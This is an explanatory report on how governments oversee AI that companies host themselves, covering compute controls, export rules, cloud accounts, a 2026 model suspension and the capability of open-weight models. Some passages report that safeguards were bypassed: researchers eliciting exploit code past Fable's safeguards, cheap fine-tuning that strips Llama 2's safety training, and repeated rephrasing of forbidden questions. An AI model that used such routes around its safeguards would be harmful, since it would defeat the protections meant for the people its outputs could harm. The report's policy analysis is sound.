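# Governing AI that companies run on their own hardware

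## What is self-hosted AI, and who can see it?

Self-hosted AI is an AI model that a company runs on hardware it owns and operates. The hardware may be on the company's premises, in its own data centre, or inside its devices, such as a car or a factory camera. Most people encounter AI through an online service such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on someone else's machines. The operator of an online service can watch how customers use the model and can cut them off. A company that hosts a model itself has no outside operator with these powers.

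Governments have so far supervised AI mainly at a few control points, meaning places in the making, supply or use of AI where an authority can observe, permit or stop it. The main ones are large data centres, advanced chips and accounts with cloud companies, which are few and easy to find. Self-hosting removes third parties who could watch, warn or refuse. Regulators still have legal authority to question, inspect and fine the company. Much of the difficulty in governing self-hosted AI is that regulators have this authority but nobody outside the company to tell them what it does.

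### How a model is made and run

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units influence one another. To produce the weights, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

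Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. It does not change the weights, and it needs far less compute (computing power, measured in operations or in the hardware that performs them) than training. A company that cannot afford to train a leading model may therefore be able to run one. It needs a copy of the weights, which are stored as a large file, and enough AI chips, which are processors built for these calculations.

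Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its skills or behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for one fine-tuning job at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which takes an afternoon according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

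Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Open-weight is narrower than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers who publish weights often withhold other components, such as the training data. Licences also vary, and *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists terms that limit commercial use, cap volume or forbid using the model to train a competitor. These terms legally bind the user, but once the user has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot enforce them by technical means and usually cannot detect a breach.

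An AI agent is a model that other software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a purchasing system, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little human help.

### Five arrangements

Who can see and stop a company's use of AI depends on who holds the weights, the logs (records of what users asked and what the model answered) and the off switch. The table shows this for five common arrangements.

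| Arrangement | Weights | Logs | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Developer | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Developer |
| Open-weight model on rented cloud machines | Customer, on the compute provider's disks | Customer; the provider has account, billing and machine-use records | Provider can close the account; customer can move elsewhere |
| Proprietary model installed on the customer's premises | On site, under the vendor's licence | Customer | Vendor has some hold if the system is connected, none remotely if it is cut off |
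| Open-weight model on owned servers | Company | Company, if it keeps any | Company |
| Developer's own model in its own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A customer using an online AI service controls little beyond what it sends. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It also has account details, billing data and usage statistics. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers where it needs to investigate severe risks.

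Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in June 2026 and required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and only someone who can look across all of them will notice. The rule also applies when the models run on other firms' clouds. On Amazon's service the retained data stays with Amazon, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that the service blocks a request if the model requires retention and the customer has chosen zero retention.

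Business customers disliked this, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing down. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a replacement that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. During the changeover, eligible customers can choose zero retention, but Anthropic's real-time filters and enforcement still apply to all traffic. Under both arrangements, Anthropic keeps the weights and the ability to shut off the model.

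Access to AI that runs on a provider's hardware can be cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company was disabling both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers who used the models through Amazon also lost access. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

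A company that wants more independence can rent machines from a compute provider, such as a cloud company, and install an open-weight model on them. The provider knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long, but doesn't necessarily know what the model is doing. If the provider closes the account, the customer can take its copy of the weights elsewhere. Many firms instead pay a specialist to run the open-weight model for them, and the specialist handles their prompts much as a developer would. This business is growing fast. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites Together AI, one such specialist, which reports that its monthly traffic rose from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) in nine months. Because figures for the use of open-weight models include this kind of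 traffic, they are a poor guide to how much companies self-host.

The term "self-hosting" is also used loosely. *Thomson* (2026), an account of one organisation's in-house AI, uses it but mentions savings on "reserved instances", which are normally cloud machines that a customer books for a long period. That arrangement still involves a compute provider, so for oversight purposes it belongs with rented machines.

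Proprietary models can also run on a customer's premises. Google offers its Gemini models this way in two versions, described in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). The air-gapped version has no connection to outside networks and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, with software that Google manages. Google's software can log every request locally. Having the weights on site does not necessarily let the customer copy them. *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* (Hecht) describes the installation as using confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted even while working on it. This technique can hide a model from the machine's owner.

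Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version, according to *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026). A vendor that manages the software in the connected version keeps some control over it, though how much would depend on the contract and the design. The licence matters for both versions. S&P Global notes that vendors can suspend or revoke commercial software licences, sometimes because a government compels them to.

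A company self-hosts AI when it runs an open-weight model on its own servers. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized firms, defines this arrangement as one in which weights, inputs and outputs all stay inside the corporate network. The developer cannot recall the model, and its usage policy becomes "a document, not a control", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it. The company also takes over the work of a service provider, which Cooley says includes monitoring usage, controlling access, filtering inappropriate content and fixing security flaws. If the company neglects these tasks, it may have no outside party to alert it.

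Finally, a developer can run its own model in its own data centre for its own staff. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that controls it, without release to customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outsiders know especially little about such systems. In principle, the developer is in the same position as any company running an open-weight model on its own servers, but there are only a few leading developers, their data centres are enormous, and their models may be stronger than any on sale.

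Ordinary companies host AI themselves to keep confidential data on site, satisfy privacy rules and make costs predictable. *Thomson* reports a saving of 19.7% on one open-weight model compared with outside inference providers. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), a study of Dutch institutions, lists higher upfront cost and heavier demands on staff, procurement and security as drawbacks. Self-hosting also limits which models a company can use. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that compared Claude Opus with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and could run only GLM-5.2 on its internal hardware.

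It is hard to say how common the practice is. In late 2025 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 515 US decision-makers at firms with annual revenue above $500 million. It found that 64% had begun to deploy AI infrastructure on their own premises and 88% expected to have done so by 2028. These are large firms describing their plans, and the question covered small trials as well as full systems. The firms still used closed models more than any other kind. Uptime Institute's *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house* (2026) predicts that most organisations will run commercial or open-weight models instead of training their own.

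### Two senses of "sovereign AI"

Vendors often sell on-premises systems as "sovereign AI". The term can mean a state's independence from foreign suppliers of chips, models and cloud services, or a company's independence from vendors. S&P Global defines it broadly enough to cover both, as the ability of "a government or organization" to control its digital destiny. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), which tests a small business's server built around one consumer graphics card, uses "sovereign" to mean simply on-premises.

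The security specialist Alistair Macrae applies a stricter test in TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*. The weights must be on hardware that the organisation owns or operates, and no vendor may be able to update the model, change its safeguards or revoke access. Google's connected product would probably fail this test, although Google markets it to customers who want sovereignty.

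The two senses can conflict. A German manufacturer that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers is independent of vendors, but its government may still see a dependence on China. This report is concerned with the company sense.

### A drug maker with two servers

A hypothetical but fairly ordinary drug maker has 2,000 staff and owns two servers with eight AI chips each. It has downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its laboratory data. Its chemists use the model for research, its personnel department uses it to rank job applicants, and its purchasing department runs agents that place orders with suppliers. The company is mainly a deployer, which uses AI, rather than a developer, which makes the model (EU law calls this a "provider"). Fine-tuning blurs the distinction a little.

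The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that a smaller open model fine-tuned on an organisation's own data does that organisation's work better than a general model from an online service. It adds that the organisation also keeps the corrections and traces its staff generate as they work.

The next table compares the records outsiders hold now with those they would hold if the drug maker used an online service on OpenAI's default terms.

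| Activity | With an online service | With its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the AI | Account details, user profiles, bills, usage statistics | The seller's invoice and delivery address; perhaps a download record at the site that hosts the model |
| Fine-tuning | Laboratory data in training files, and the fine-tuning jobs, until the company deletes them | None |
| Research | Chemists' questions and the answers, for up to 30 days, with results from automated abuse detection | None |
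| Ranking applicants | Applications and rankings, in the same 30-day logs | Applicants have their own applications and the company's replies |
| Placing orders | Agents' instructions and actions in the logs, and stored agent data until deletion | Suppliers have the orders and banks have the payments, with no sign that an agent was involved |

Stricter privacy settings would remove only part of what is in the middle column. OpenAI does not offer zero retention for fine-tuning jobs, uploaded files or its agents service, and it would still have the account and billing records.

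In the right-hand column, the surviving records show that the drug maker bought powerful computers, hires people and buys supplies, but not how these facts are connected. The records that would connect them, such as the prompts, the rankings and the agents' histories, exist only if the drug maker set up its software to keep them, and they last for as long as it chooses or the law requires.

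## Why did governments choose data centres, chips and cloud accounts?

The drug maker's two servers are nearly invisible to regulators, who have mostly looked for much larger machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind that choice. An AI system needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and the paper argues that compute is the easiest of these for a state to govern. Once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit what a state may do to control it. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two users cannot use the same computing power at once.

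### What makes compute governable

The argument rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs so much power and space. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site like that can cover several football fields and needs permits. By one estimate they cite, only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The drug maker's two servers, if they were of the same type, would draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in an equipment room. Satellite images of even the largest sites don't show which models are inside.

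Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it. Anyone else who wants to use the chip must buy it or rent time on it, and a state can block either transaction. Such blocking works best before a sale, because afterwards the buyer holds the chip and decides who may use it.

Compute is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. They can then multiply the two by running time to estimate the total compute that went into a model.

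A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors that data centres use for AI. A government with influence over these firms can affect supply almost everywhere.

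According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties can give a state three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through reports of large training runs or a register of chips. Allocation is influencing who gets compute, by subsidising it for universities or denying it to a rival country. Enforcement is preventing or punishing violations, for instance by having cloud companies withdraw service from a customer who breaks the rules. The co-authors disagree about which possible measures would be desirable.

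Sastry and colleagues expected governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but thought such rules insufficient against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so authorities would struggle to find every copy, and one copy could do great harm if, say, someone used it to design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted governments to monitor AI development as well, because the hardware it uses is easy to spot. Their case for compute controls assumed that many running copies would escape notice, and a company that hosts an open-weight model on a few servers has one of those copies.

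### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Many AI developers rent their compute, so regulators can work through the private firms that supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. It compares these roles with aviation, where the law already requires airlines to do similar work.

| Role | Airline | Compute provider |
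|---|---|---|
| Securer | Maintains a security plan | Protects weights and data from theft, and large AI services from attack |
| Record keeper | Keeps passenger records | Records how much compute each customer uses |
| Verifier | Checks passengers' identities | Checks who customers are and whether their training runs exceed a reporting threshold |
| Enforcer | Refuses boarding | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules |

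Providers could do much of this with the billing details and technical data they already need to charge customers and run the machines. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute it used. But to check what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need to see the customer's code and data, or use cryptographic methods that still need development. Customers might also disguise their workloads.

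The proposal by Heim and colleagues covers customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. It also covers developers that own their data centres, to stop companies from escaping the rules by calling their compute use internal. But the records on those developers come from the developers themselves, not from an independent party.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has used the chip supply chain mainly against China. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, along with the equipment and software for making advanced chips. The controls covered data-centre chips but not consumer products such as gaming chips. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting China's ability to obtain technology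 for modernising its military.

In January 2025 the Biden administration greatly expanded export controls with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and added controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

It then loosened the controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence to export such chips to China. They now decide case by case, if the exporter meets certain conditions:

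- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The last two conditions give the US government some information about who uses the chips after the sale. But they apply only when the exporter needs a licence, and few chips are now exported under one. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in the third quarter and stopped shipping them in November. The Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving around 600,000 chips stuck in Hong Kong.

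Export controls don't apply to a sale within the United States, so no export official reviews the purchase when an American drug maker buys servers from an American supplier.

### Thresholds for training

Governments have also used compute to decide which developers must report to them. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model might help someone design a biological weapon. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

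President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California adopted the 10^26 figure later that year in a law on leading AI developers.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, would have been above the European threshold but below the American one.

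Either number is far beyond an ordinary company's reach. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting the computing power for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, though the chip speeds and rental prices in their own calculation imply closer to $500 million. On the same assumptions, the drug maker's 16 chips would need more than 600 years to reach 10^26 operations and more than 60 to reach 10^25.

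The thresholds measure the number of operations used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 surpassed humans at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10^23 operations. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less compute, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. And a training threshold places no duty on a company that only downloads and runs the model, though the developer's duties may make that model safer.

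### Cloud accounts and rented chips abroad

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to introduce know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to check and record who their customers are. According to Heim and colleagues, US providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version. Revoking the order removed the basis for the training reports, but the identification duty also rested on a January 2021 order, so the department could in principle still finish that part. The proposal did not cover domestic customers training frontier models, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include.

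Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. Chinese customers could also rent machines inside the United States. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

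Supporters of tighter rules find it inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would extend export controls to remote access. Tan sets out the objections. China could retaliate by restricting supplies of rare earths, as it did in 2025. Cloud companies would have to see through shell companies and masked internet addresses, and the export-control agency is already overstretched. Customers might switch to Chinese hardware. US agencies can also obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, and they would lose this source on any Chinese developer that moved from an American cloud to its own machines. It is unclear how valuable the information is, but this last objection applies to any policy that makes renting less attractive than owning.

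The Trump administration didn't wait for Congress. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites.

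The rule uses chip sales to get information about cloud customers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not or cannot identify its customers adequately, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence. Operators that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against a cloud company that must keep buying new chips, and weaker against an operator that already has all the hardware it wants. The rule also seems to leave American data centres alone, since supplying them is not an export.

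The change will affect some ordinary self-hosters. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence, whoever the buyer is, because Washington suspects that chips sent there may end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. US officials would therefore learn of a Malaysian drug maker's purchase of two servers with such chips, but not of an American drug maker's. They would have no regular view of what the Malaysian company did with the servers afterwards.

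The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, so the details may still change.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an order that applied export controls to a model instead of a chip. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular leading model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, using the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

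Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the letter suspending access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by late that evening.

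Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier K2 models and could not recall them even if a government ordered it to.

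The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order as an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a company that it needs a licence for an export. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, although its order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

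The difficulty is that someone who sends a question to an online model receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

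Handing over the weights would fit the legal definition of an export much better. But in practice, the government has the most power over a model while the developer keeps the weights. The order worked within hours because one company controlled all access to Fable and Mythos, and it chose to comply before any court had tested the legal theory.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change.

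By then the government had gained concessions from Anthropic as well as a temporary suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious misuse and compute for government research. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the government had similarly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

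### Limits that the 2024 paper accepted

Sastry and colleagues advised governments to exempt small-scale AI hardware and non-AI chips from compute controls. They feared that broader monitoring would expose people's private lives and trade secrets, burden the economy and concentrate too much power in the state. A narrow scope seemed workable because AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

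The drug maker's chips may be the type that export controls cover, but it has 16 of them, and the oversight proposed in this advice is for industrial quantities.

Sastry and colleagues also expected more AI to fall outside government control over time, because each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability and each dollar buys more operations. (The next section looks at how far this has gone.) They still expected the most capable models to need enormous amounts of compute, which would keep the leading developers within governments' reach. Control over the largest data centres may therefore be enough for a long time if the worry is who has the best model. But if the worry is an ability that becomes dangerous at some fixed level, such as designing a pathogen, models with that ability will eventually run on hardware nobody is watching.

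Altering a model after training can also take very little hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments would have to find other policies for models that need so little hardware. They also suggested using the compute that governments can control to develop defences against misuse of the compute they can't.

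## How capable is the AI a company can run on its own hardware?

Training a leading model on the drug maker's 16 chips would take centuries. Running one takes far less computation, and what the chips can run depends largely on how much memory they have and how fast they can read it.

### What fits in memory

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the chips' own memory. The space they take, in bytes, is the number of weights (usually called parameters) times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion needs 500 GB.

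Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. Rounding saves memory but can make the model less accurate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the developer, Z.ai, seems to serve the same version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that rounding had not made the model much less accurate. Rounding to 4 bits carries a greater risk of lost accuracy, although some developers now publish 4-bit weights.

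If each of the drug maker's servers contains eight Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 GB of memory per chip, each server has 640 GB. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take up 500 GB, leaving 140 GB free on one server. The server needs some of that for working memory, which holds intermediate results for every conversation in progress and grows with the length of the text.

The next table applies the formula to four large open-weight models. *China's Kimi K3 Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Five Major Benchmark Wins* (The Merkle) gives the sizes of three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists the fourth, Amazon's Ergo, at 1.1 trillion parameters.

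| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | On the drug maker's two servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | Fits on one at 4 bits, needs both at 8 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | Fits on one at 4 bits, needs both at 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | Needs both at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Too large |

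Kimi K3's published files total about 1,560 GB, a little more than the formula suggests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. That is close to the minimum recommended by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more chips and considers Kimi K3 too big for most people who download it.

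An eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much cheaper machines can hold useful models. Kapook (2026) puts the mid-2026 price of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, at about $4,000. The computer can hold a 120-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

### How fast it runs

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read every weight that the model uses. The next token depends on the last one, so the chips can't start on it early. Once a weight arrives, it takes only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, so with a single user it spends most of its time waiting for memory. This sets a rough upper limit on speed:

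tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so the eight in one server can read 26.8 TB per second. If Ergo used all its weights for every token, the server would have to read 550 GB for each token and could write at most 49 tokens per second.

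But Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, for instance, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its parameters per token, or 27.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which raises the limit to about 970 tokens per second. The hardware must still hold every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

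On a cheap machine, the number of parameters a model uses per token can decide whether it is usable at all. The DGX Spark reads only about 273 GB per second from memory. At that rate, a 120-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would write fewer than five tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is about the same size but uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, which raises the limit to more than 100 tokens a second.

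Real speeds are usually well below these limits because the chips must also read the working memory and exchange results. Some software partly gets around the limit by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass.

A server is much more efficient with many simultaneous users, because it can read the model's weights once to produce the next token for dozens of conversations. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from this when there are few users, since different conversations use different experts. A cloud service with customers in every time zone can keep its chips busy more easily than a company whose employees go home in the evening.

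### How far behind the best closed models

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, first reached that score.

The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are Raschka's and use an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. A model's lag grows after release until a better open-weight model appears, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by 3 December.

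Ergo is the more relevant of the two for the drug maker because it fits on one of the company's servers. Its score on a general index matches that of Claude Fable 5, one of the models that the US government had suspended for foreigners in June. That doesn't establish that Ergo is as good at hacking, the ability that worried officials. Rounding Ergo's weights to 4 bits could also lower its score.

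Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and in May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

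CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. It used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted these abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally. V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose implied a lag of only about two months.

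The choice of benchmarks explains much of this difference. V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 on some tests and far behind on others, so any average depends on how many of each it includes. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other languages, and 46% against 79% on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles.

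Public benchmarks also tend to overstate how capable open-weight models are. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks put them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself on rented cloud machines.

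Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, raises a different objection to the tests run by CAISI and Epoch AI. Both organizations test coding with simple, standard tools and a fixed limit on tokens, whereas AI developers train their models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code. So their results may not match what a programmer sees at work.

CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was better. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months, and level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on cyber tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but on longer ones it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the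 most recent cyber estimate, from 16 October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

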